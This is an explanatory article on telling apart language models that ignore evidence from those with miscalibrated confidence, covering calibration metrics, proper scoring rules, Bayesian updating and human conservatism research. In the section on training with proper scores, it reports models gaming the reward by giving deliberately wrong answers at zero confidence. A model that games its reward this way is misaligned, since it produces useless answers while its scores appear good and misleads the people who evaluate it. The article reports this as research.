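# Telling a language model that ignores evidence from one with miscalibrated confidence

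## What calibration measures and what updating means

A user can ask a language model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. Researchers can also compute confidence from the model's output probabilities or from its repeated answers to the same question. Calibration measures how closely this confidence matches how often the answers are right. Belief updating is how the confidence changes when the model receives new information.

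Calibration and updating are easy to confuse in a case like this one. A user asks a chatbot what year a bridge opened, and the chatbot gives a year and states 95% confidence. The user pastes in a paragraph from the town archive that gives a different year and asks again. The chatbot repeats its first answer, still at 95%.

The archive paragraph may have had no effect on the chatbot's confidence when it should have, or the confidence may have been badly off from the start. A chatbot that starts out far too sure can give the paragraph as much weight as it deserves and still barely change its confidence, as the arithmetic at the end of this section shows.

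Ignoring evidence is a fault in how confidence changes. A model ignores a piece of evidence if its confidence in a claim is the same with the evidence as without it, even though the evidence is more or less likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. This is the extreme case of under-updating, which means changing confidence less than the evidence warrants. Over-updating means changing it more than the evidence warrants.

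A model is miscalibrated if, across many answers it gives with the same confidence, the share that are correct differs from that confidence.

The bridge case alone establishes neither fault. A perfectly calibrated model can be right or wrong on a single answer given at 95% confidence, so testing calibration requires many answers. One claim can be enough to test updating, but the test requires the model's confidence before and after it sees the evidence, and an independent estimate of how much the evidence should change that confidence.

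### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for several different quantities. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used for three of them, and they differ considerably.

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is stated confidence, the probability that the model gives in words or numbers. Yang and colleagues show the model a question and the full answer it gave, ask for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), and divide that number by 100. This method works with any chatbot.

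Token probability is read from the model's output layer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each step the output layer assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Yang and colleagues show the model the same question and answer with the options "A. True" and "B. False", then record the probability of the token A, so the model never writes a percentage. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can also read the probability of the answer letter. Both methods require access to the output probabilities, which not every developer provides.

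The last way to measure confidence is by agreement among repeated samples. Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Yang and colleagues generate ten answers and use the share that match the first as the confidence score. The first answer always matches itself, so the lowest possible score is 10%.

Most published methods are variants of these. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 of them. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen use consistency between answers, and four ask the model directly.

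The readings can disagree. A chatbot could write "95%" while its token probability for "True" is 0.80 and only seven of its ten samples match. In the bridge case, the token probability could fall after the archive paragraph while the written number stays the same. A later section covers the dispute over whether the written number expresses anything like a belief. Agreement among samples can also mislead, since a model can produce the same wrong answer ten times in a row. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) mentions this problem as the reason for comparing answers across different models, which tend to make different mistakes.

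### Calibration, worked through on ten answers

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of calibration for neural networks. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, the answers it gives with confidence p have probability p of being right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Nobody can check every p with a finite number of answers, so researchers sort answers with similar confidence into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers.

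Take ten answers with only two levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The model is overconfident at both levels. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, because one more right answer in the upper group would make that group 100% correct and turn its overconfidence into underconfidence. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in a wide bin can cancel out.

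The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins. A right answer at 90% contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong answer at 90% contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. Lower is better, and a forecaster who puts 50% on everything scores 0.25.

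Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). He summed the squared errors over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 rather than from 0 to 1 as it does today. The ten rain forecasts in his worked table score 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale.

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they thought. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Lower Brier scores are better, and an honest report has the lowest expected score. If a forecaster believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 and reports r, their expected score is 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r², which equals 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². An honest report of 0.7 gives 0.21,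 a report of 0.9 gives 0.25, and a report of 1 gives 0.30.

A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for the honest 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. A proper rule removes any expected gain from misreporting a belief, but it does not make the belief itself any better.

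ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so a model can score perfectly on it even when its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, six of the ten answers are right, so a model that put 60% on every one would have an ECE of zero.

That ability is called discrimination, and it is how well confidence ranks true claims above false ones, however high or low the numbers are overall. Researchers often measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Chance would give 0.5, and a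 perfect ranking would give 1.

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them. He split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a reading that makes the parts easy to compute. Replace each confidence level with the share of answers that were in fact right at that level, so that 90% becomes 80% and 60% becomes 40%. The Brier score falls from 0.225 to 0.200. The difference, 0.025, is the reliability term, the part of the score that comes from having the wrong numbers on the labels. (The name is misleading, because a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability term of zero.)

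Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who knows only that 60% of the answers are right and gives 60% every time. It equals 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and depends on the set of answers, not on the model's confidence in them. Resolution is how much the relabelled forecasts improve on this constant forecast, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. Siegert calls a forecaster with zero resolution "uninformed", because none of its forecast values then identifies events that are more or less likely than average.

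| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40%, relabelled | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 60% throughout | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, and the first row's is worse. The overconfident original has a better Brier score than the constant 60%, because its better resolution outweighs its worse reliability. Relabelling doesn't change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. Relabelling requires knowing which answers were right, so in practice researchers work out the new labels on one set of questions and apply them to another.

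One model can have a lower ECE than another only because it is more accurate. When a model gives every answer the same confidence, its ECE is the distance between that confidence and its accuracy. If two models put 90% on every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10 and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. Yang and colleagues object to treating such a difference as a sign that one model judges its confidence better. The more accurate model is literally closer to being calibrated, but its 90% is no more useful for identifying which of its answers are wrong.

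### Bayes' rule and the size of an update

All the measures so far describe confidence at a single moment. Researchers use Bayes' rule to work out how far confidence should move in response to evidence. The rule calculates the posterior, a claim's probability after the evidence, from the prior, its probability before the evidence, and the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

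Suppose a railway line closes for repairs on 20% of Sundays. The station puts up a notice on 60% of the Sundays with a closure, and staff forget to take down an old notice on 10% of the others. Seeing a notice is therefore evidence of a closure with a likelihood ratio of 60 / 10 = 6. Out of 100 Sundays, 20 have a closure, and 12 of those have a notice. The other 80 have no closure, but 8 of them have a notice. A closure occurs on 12 of the 20 Sundays with a notice, so a traveller who sees one should raise the probability of a closure from 20% to a posterior of 60%.

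Bayes' rule reaches the same result faster in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 6 gives 1.5, or 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60%. If notices hung at the station equally often with and without a closure, the ratio would be 1 and the traveller would be right to keep the estimate at 20%.

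Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), is the log-odds of a claim, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, trace the basic results about this quantity to the statistician I. J. Good and to Alan Turing. The rule becomes

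posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

In base-2 logarithms, each unit (a bit) is a doubling of the odds, and the traveller starts at −2, adds 2.58 and ends at 0.58. Some researchers prefer decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, so a likelihood ratio of 6 is about 7.8 decibans. The choice of unit doesn't affect the argument.

On the log-odds scale, a given likelihood ratio produces the same shift wherever the belief starts. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, from an online reference work on mathematics, recommends log-odds over probabilities for this reason. In percentage points, the same ratio produces very different shifts depending on the starting belief. The next table uses evidence that is six times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true, a likelihood ratio of 1/6.

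| Confidence before | Odds before | Odds after | Confidence after | Change in points | Change in log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.17 | 14.3% | −35.7 | −2.58 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.67 | 40.0% | −40.0 | −2.58 |
| 95% | 19 | 3.17 | 76.0% | −19.0 | −2.58 |
| 99% | 99 | 16.5 | 94.3% | −4.7 | −2.58 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 166.5 | 99.4% | −0.5 | −2.58 |

Probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but raises the odds about tenfold, from 99 to 999. Weak evidence changes a probability p by roughly p × (1 − p) times the weight of the evidence in natural logarithms. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so the same weak evidence moves a 50% belief about 250 times as many percentage points as a 99.9% belief. At exactly 0 or 1 the log-odds are infinite, and no finite amount of evidence moves them. Anyone who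 measures updates in log-odds therefore has to decide separately how to handle a stated confidence of 100%.

In the bridge case, if the archive paragraph is six times more probable when the chatbot's year is wrong, a confidence of 95% should fall to 76%. If 95% is the chatbot's real confidence, staying there means it has treated the paragraph as having a likelihood ratio of 1. But the chatbot may write "95%" whenever it is close to certain. If its real odds were 999 to 1, a correct update would lower them to 166.5 to 1, and it could write "95%" both times. The fault would then be in its starting confidence and its reporting scale.

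Evidence sensitivity is the shift in a model's confidence divided by the shift that the evidence warrants. Log-odds are the natural unit for both. With the earlier prior of 20% and likelihood ratio of 6, a model that moves to 60% has a sensitivity of 1. One that moves only to 30% has shifted by 0.78 bits instead of the warranted 2.58, so its sensitivity is 0.30 and it is under-updating. A model that moves to 80% has a sensitivity of 1.55 and is over-updating, while one that stays at 20% has a sensitivity of zero. The measure's main weakness is that someone has to know how large a shift the evidence warrants. The likelihood ratio follows from the set-up in the railway example, but for a paragraph from a town archive it has to come from somewhere else, such as a record of how often paragraphs of that kind turn out to be right.

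Two observers with the same confidence before the evidence can also be right to update by different amounts. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one observer has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and another has seen twenty heads in forty. If both began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, both now give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Suppose it lands heads. For an observer who has seen k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1) / (n + 2), so the observer with the short record moves to 3/5, or 60%, and the one with the long record to 22/43, or about 51%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly. The new head has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the short record and about 1.05 for the long one, because the second observer had already learned most of what there is to learn about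 the coin from the forty earlier tosses.

A small change can therefore be correct, and a reading of 50% alone does not show what change to expect. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) apply this point to scientific claims in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. A stated probability alone does not show whether a model used the evidence in front of it or relied on what it already held about the hypothesis, so they ask the model for a probability with no evidence and then again as evidence accumulates.

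## The view that a good calibration test is enough

One response to the bridge case is that a separate test of updating is unnecessary. A chatbot that ignores archive paragraphs will keep stating 95% confidence in cases where far fewer than 95% of its answers are right, and a thorough calibration test should detect this. The view is most convincing when the test includes a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, as well as the ECE.

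### Why ignoring evidence costs points

In the railway example, the line closes on 20% of Sundays. A traveller who never looks at the notice board and says 20% every week is perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A traveller who reads the board says 60% on the 20 Sundays in 100 that have a notice and 10% on the other 80, of which 8 have a closure. The second traveller's expected score is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.12, which is 0.04 better than the first's.

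*Beyond calibration* (2022), a paper on neural networks, splits the expected loss under a strictly proper score into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. With the Brier score, calibration loss is the reliability term from the previous section. Grouping loss comes from giving the same number to cases whose true probabilities differ. Irreducible loss remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probability of every case. If the board is the only evidence available, the traveller who ignores it has a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.04 and an irreducible loss of 0.12.

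The result holds beyond this example. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) shows that more information improves the expected score of an ideal forecast unless it leaves the forecast unchanged. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) similarly shows that, among people who start from the same prior, whoever has more information expects the better score. Both results assume that forecasters use their information correctly, and neither covers a forecaster who starts from a bad prior.

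A second argument for the view is that calibration can be checked separately at each level of evidence. The traveller who always says 20% is off by 40 points on Sundays with a notice and by 10 points on other Sundays. The weighted average gap is 16 points, although the pooled ECE is zero.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on language models in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, computing the ECE for each turn of a conversation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, trivia questions and followed up with messages designed to make it change its answer. They computed its confidence from token probabilities. The ECE was 6.4 points on the first turn and 26.4 on the second, but only 9.4 when pooled over all turns.

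Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, grouped guesses by how much of the information had arrived. In one task the model had to name a city from hints that came one at a time. Llama 3.1 8B was right 14.5% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 75 points on average across the stages. Its confidence also did not tend to rise as hints came in (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, was −0.07). An error this large would show up in a pooled test too. They also replaced real hints with a placebo exchange (the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes") to check whether confidence follows information or just the length of the conversation.

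### Training on proper scores

If a proper score rewards good use of evidence, developers can train models on it directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the usual way of training reasoning models, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model also states a confidence q, and the reward becomes

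reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01.

Because the Brier score is proper, reporting q honestly earns the highest expected reward for any given answer. Damani and colleagues also prove that, when q is honestly reported, the answer most likely to be right earns the highest expected reward. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p², which rises with p.

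The second property depends on the choice of score. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, an answer that has a 20% chance of being right and is given with 20% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and in a toy prediction task it almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. Its Brier score, ECE and accuracy were all 0.00. They also trained a model on the Brier score alone, with no reward for being right, and it collapsed in the same way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from two paragraphs.

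A language model that states confidence in its own answer also chooses the answer, whereas a weather forecaster has no influence over whether it rains. The model can therefore get a perfect Brier score by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. A low Brier score means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it.

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues divided HotpotQA questions into three equal groups and removed neither key paragraph from the first, one from the second and both from the third. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 of these examples and compared it with a model they trained only to be correct. On HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, the first model had an ECE of 0.03 and the second 0.37. Their accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On new questions from the modified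 set, the first model had an AUROC of 0.80 and the second 0.50.

Their claims are about accuracy and calibration, not updating. They say that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks often remains high, and that the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Because the three groups contain different questions, the results don't show how confidence on one question changes when a missing paragraph is put back.

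Other researchers have trained models on proper scores. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward formula by averaging over how much risk a user might accept before preferring no answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to each confidence level from 0 to 100. A later section covers the models that Igoe and colleagues trained on proper scores to judge biology hypotheses.

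In practice this training can improve average calibration without teaching a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B. The ECE fell during training but the AUROC did not rise. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's responses had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning only adjusts behaviour that the model produces during training, so confidence values that rarely appear hardly change. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Even so, across eight mathematics benchmarks the AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.86 by first fine-tuning the model on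 examples covering the full range of confidence values.

### The forecaster that always gives the base rate

The main objection to this view is that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring all evidence. A forecaster that always states the base rate, the overall share of cases in which the answer is right, does this, like the constant 60% in the previous section.

Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time with weak evidence and 80% of the time with strong evidence, and the two kinds of evidence are equally common. Its confidence is 50% in both cases. Half its answers are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But its confidence is 30 points too high with weak evidence and 30 points too low with strong evidence, a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 in both cases.

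A defender of the view can correctly reply that the Brier score reflects this. The model scores 0.25, and one that said 20% and 80% would get a better score, 0.16. But someone who always gives 50% for the toss of a fair coin also scores 0.25, without ignoring any evidence. A tester has to know that 0.16 was possible before treating 0.25 as a sign of ignored evidence.

Damani and colleagues trained one model only to be correct, and it came close to being a base-rate forecaster. It stated a confidence between 85% and 100% on almost every question. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it happened to be right 91% of the time.

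| Model on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be correct | 90.8% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Trained with RLCR | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The model whose confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones scores better on both ECE and the Brier score. Damani and colleagues call the match between its confidence and its accuracy spurious.

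Conversely, a model that uses evidence but reports its confidence on a distorted scale can get about the same Brier score as one that uses no evidence. Igoe and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than a base-rate forecaster's.

### Splitting the error in two

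Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, turn the objection into a theorem and a test. They call the evidence available to a model at a given moment its evidence state, and they show the same problem to a model in several states. For each state they estimate the model's success probability, the chance that it will answer correctly from that evidence. They then ask for a confidence before the model gives any answer, and it has to meet two criteria:

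- Calibration: across all states with confidence c, the average success probability is c.
- Evidence sensitivity: between any two states of the same problem, confidence changes by as much as the success probability does.

Li and colleagues measure the second criterion in probability points, but evidence sensitivity, as defined in the previous section, is a ratio of shifts in log-odds.

The mean squared error of a confidence is the sum of two terms. The error between problems is the squared difference between average confidence and average success on each problem. The error within problems is half the average squared gap between the change in confidence and the change in success, over all ordered pairs of states, including each state paired with itself. In the two-state example, success rises by 0.6 and the 50% forecaster's confidence doesn't change. Two of the four ordered pairs have a squared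 gap of 0.36 and the other two have none, so the average is 0.18. Half of that is 0.09, which is the forecaster's whole error.

The split works out as follows for four models that face this same problem.

| Confidence with weak evidence | Confidence with strong evidence | Error between problems | Error within problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
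| 80% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 98.5% | 0.154 | 0.043 | 0.197 |

The first and third models ignore the evidence and have the same error within the problem. Li and colleagues point out that any constant confidence makes this error equal to the variance of success within the problem. The second model is 20 points too confident throughout, but its confidence changes by the right amount.

The last row is a problem for the view. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 16. The fourth model starts too high, at 80% (odds of 4), and multiplies its odds by the same 16, which gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%. By Bayes' rule its update is correct, and its only fault is its starting point. Yet its total error is higher than that of the third model, which started in the same place and ignored the evidence. The theorems about extra information don't rule this out, because they apply to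 ideal forecasts. The split doesn't isolate the fault either, since the fourth model also has an error within the problem. Separating a bad start from a bad update requires the log-odds scale, which the next section uses.

### Testing the same problem with different evidence

Li and colleagues built their evidence states from two sets of clinical cases and one set of factual questions. They sampled 50 real emergency admissions from MIMIC for each of four abdominal diseases, and the model has to choose between the four. The MedQA cases come from US medical licensing questions, and the model has to name the diagnosis itself. Li and colleagues divided each clinical case into history, physical examination, imaging and other tests. Most evidence states combine the history with a different selection of the other parts.

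The factual questions come from MuSiQue and take three steps to answer. For example, to find who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia, the model needs one paragraph to identify the religion as Islam, another to identify the convert as Ali, and a third to identify the arbitrator. The states range from the question alone to the question with all three paragraphs. Li and colleagues filled any gaps with related but unhelpful paragraphs in every state except the question-only one, so the model always saw three paragraphs there and could not judge its evidence by their number.

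For each state, the model answered ten times, and the share of correct answers was the success rate. The model then responded to a separate prompt about whether the information was sufficient, with A for answering now and S for seeking more. The confidence is the token probability of A relative to S. SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation) trains the model so that this probability matches the success rate. Its loss function, binary cross-entropy, is a strictly proper scoring rule, and lowering it provably lowers an upper bound on both error terms.

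They measured updating with a "change correlation". For each pair of states in which one has more evidence, they calculated the change in confidence and the change in success rate, then correlated the two over the test set. They compared SuffiCE with the untrained probability, stated confidence, and Platt scaling, which rescales the untrained probability with a two-parameter curve without changing the order of the cases. The results below are for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on MIMIC. The Brier scores compare confidence with success rates over ten answers, so they are lower than scores against single outcomes would be.

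| Method | Brier score | AUROC | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained token probability | 0.219 | 0.686 | 0.320 |
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.686 | 0.247 |
| Platt scaling | 0.124 | 0.686 | 0.296 |
| SuffiCE | 0.105 | 0.844 | 0.474 |

Rescaling accounts for 0.095 of the 0.114 points by which SuffiCE improves the Brier score, yet the rescaled confidence follows changes in success slightly worse than it did before rescaling. Someone who looked only at the Brier score would wrongly conclude that rescaling had fixed most of the problem.

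Rescaling sometimes helps more. For Qwen3.8-27B on MuSiQue, it raised the change correlation from 0.274 to 0.423, because stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another changes the size of each shift in confidence. SuffiCE reached 0.717 for the same model and dataset.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern after training Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA and testing it on MIMIC, where right answers are much more common. Its Brier score was worse than before training (0.167 against 0.124), but its change correlation was better (0.316 against 0.247). Some of its ability to recognise useful evidence carried over to the new cases, but its overall level of confidence didn't.

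The change correlation also doesn't show whether updates are large enough, since a model that always moved its confidence a tenth as far as it should would have a perfect correlation. Li and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between the change in confidence and the change in success. SuffiCE has the smallest gap in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception is Kimi K2.6 on MIMIC, where its gap is 0.188 and the gap for stated confidence is 0.182. In about three quarters of those pairs the success rate changed by at most 0.1, so a confidence that barely moves does well, and a test of updating needs cases in which the evidence makes a difference.

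### How much of the view survives

A base-rate forecaster passes a pooled calibration test, so that test is not enough. Scoring a model across varied evidence comes much closer to being enough, and SuffiCE itself trains on a proper score. To test how much the variety matters, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with the same loss and number of steps, but only on problems with complete evidence. On MIMIC, its change correlation was 0.251, barely above the untrained model's 0.247, while training on varied evidence gave 0.393. On MuSiQue, training on complete evidence alone raised the correlation from 0.356 to 0.532, and training on varied evidence raised it to 0.666.

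The test also has to group cases by the right levels of evidence. When Li and colleagues showed a model two of the three supporting paragraphs for a MuSiQue question, it usually succeeded only if the paragraph for the last step was among them. With just the first two steps of a chain like the one about the arbitrator, the success rate was 0.06, but the model's confidence before training was 0.71. SuffiCE lowered that confidence to 0.16. Grouping cases by the number of useful paragraphs would mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones.

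Even with well-chosen levels, this kind of score can miss the fault in the bridge case, because Li and colleagues compare confidence with the model's own success rate. A chatbot that gives the same year whatever the archive paragraph says is as likely to be right with the paragraph as without it, so unchanged confidence meets the second criterion. If that confidence also matches the success rate, the chatbot passes both. To catch the fault, a tester has to ask how probable one fixed claim is, such as that the bridge opened in a particular year, with and without the paragraph.

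## The view that changing the evidence separates the two

On this view, comparing a model's answers before and after it sees evidence of known strength can show whether it ignores evidence or started out with the wrong confidence, which a single answer cannot show.

The archive paragraph gives the year the bridge opened. Suppose the paragraph is nine times more probable if that year is right than if it is wrong. Four chatbots read it, and all four then put the probability that the year is right at 10%.

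- Model A ignores the paragraph. It said 10% before reading it.
- Model B started at 1.2%, too sure that the claim was false, and gave the paragraph its full weight.
- Model C half-trusts the archive. It started at 3.6% and treated the likelihood ratio as 3 instead of 9.
- Model D gives the paragraph its full weight but reports only half its log-odds. Its internal confidence rises from 0.14% to 1.2%, and it writes 3.6% and then 10%.

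Logarithms to base 3 keep the numbers whole. The paragraph has a weight of evidence of 2, and a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) has log-odds of −2.

| Model | Reported before | Reported after | Shift in log-odds | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ignores the evidence | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| B, started too sure | 1.2% | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| C, half-trusts the source | 3.6% | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
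| D, compressed scale | 3.6% | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |

The answers from before the paragraph are enough to identify A and B. C and D gave the same two numbers for different reasons, so telling them apart requires more tests.

### Poker chips and human conservatism

Psychologists began testing people this way in the 1960s, with bags of poker chips. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of this research, quotes an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. People are asked how probable it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn.

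Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the net evidence is equal to four red chips. The odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the correct answer is 97%. Most people say 70% or 80%. A single red chip would justify 70%, so that answer has an evidence sensitivity of 0.25, while 80% has a sensitivity of 0.41. The contents of the urns fix the likelihood ratio, so nobody can defend 70% by saying that the evidence was weaker than it looked.

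In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) reported three experiments that varied the priors, the amount and strength of the data, the payoffs and the way people gave their answers. People usually changed their estimates by less than Bayes' rule prescribes, a pattern psychologists call conservatism, and the shortfall was smaller when each piece of data was weaker. Edwards (1968) summarized this research in *Conservatism in human information processing*, writing that people's opinions change in an orderly way but too little. He estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 0.2 and 0.5.

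### The regression

A single sensitivity score assumes that people carry their starting belief over correctly and go wrong only in using the evidence. The economist David Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, tested whether people neglect their prior information, using a more general model than Bayes' rule. In log-odds it becomes

reported posterior log-odds = c + a × prior log-odds + b × weight of evidence

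Under Bayes' rule, a and b are 1 and c is 0. Researchers collect many sets of prior, evidence and posterior, and estimate the three coefficients by linear regression. Grether's participants only guessed which state was true, so he fitted a logistic version. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2024) describes the three-coefficient model as the most popular for empirical work on belief updating.

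The coefficient b is the weight given to the evidence, and its values mean the same as those of evidence sensitivity.

The coefficient a is the weight given to the prior. When it is below 1, people act as if their starting point had been closer to 50% than it was, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In a well-known demonstration that Benjamin describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave two groups the same description of a man and asked how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group learned that the description came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that it came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the two groups should have differed by a factor of 5.4. The average answers were 50% and 55%, so the odds differed by a factor of 1.2, which makes a about 0.12.

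The constant c is a bias towards one answer regardless of the prior and the evidence. A model that tends to agree with any claim put to it would have a positive c.

If the regression uses each chatbot's own reported prior, all four have a = 1 and c = 0. The value of b is 0 for A, 1 for B, and 0.5 for C and D. B gets perfect coefficients even though its prior was far too confident, because the regression measures only how each chatbot updates from its prior.

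Across eight experiments in which people saw evidence piece by piece, Benjamin finds an average weight of 0.53 on the evidence and 0.88 on the prior. People differed widely around these averages, and in several studies a third to a half of participants did not update at all after a signal. A group of half A's and half B's would have an average b of 0.5 with no C's in it. One of the studies attributes the low average to the people who never updated, while others still found under-updating after excluding them. A language model could likewise ignore the evidence on some questions and use it fully on others, so a tester should look at the individual shifts as well as the coefficient.

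### Distrust or a compressed scale

Psychologists faced the problem of telling C from D in people. *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) lists three possible causes of conservatism. People may misjudge how strong each piece of evidence is, as C does. They may judge each piece correctly but combine it badly with what they already believed. Or they may update correctly but avoid extreme numbers when reporting the result, which resembles D.

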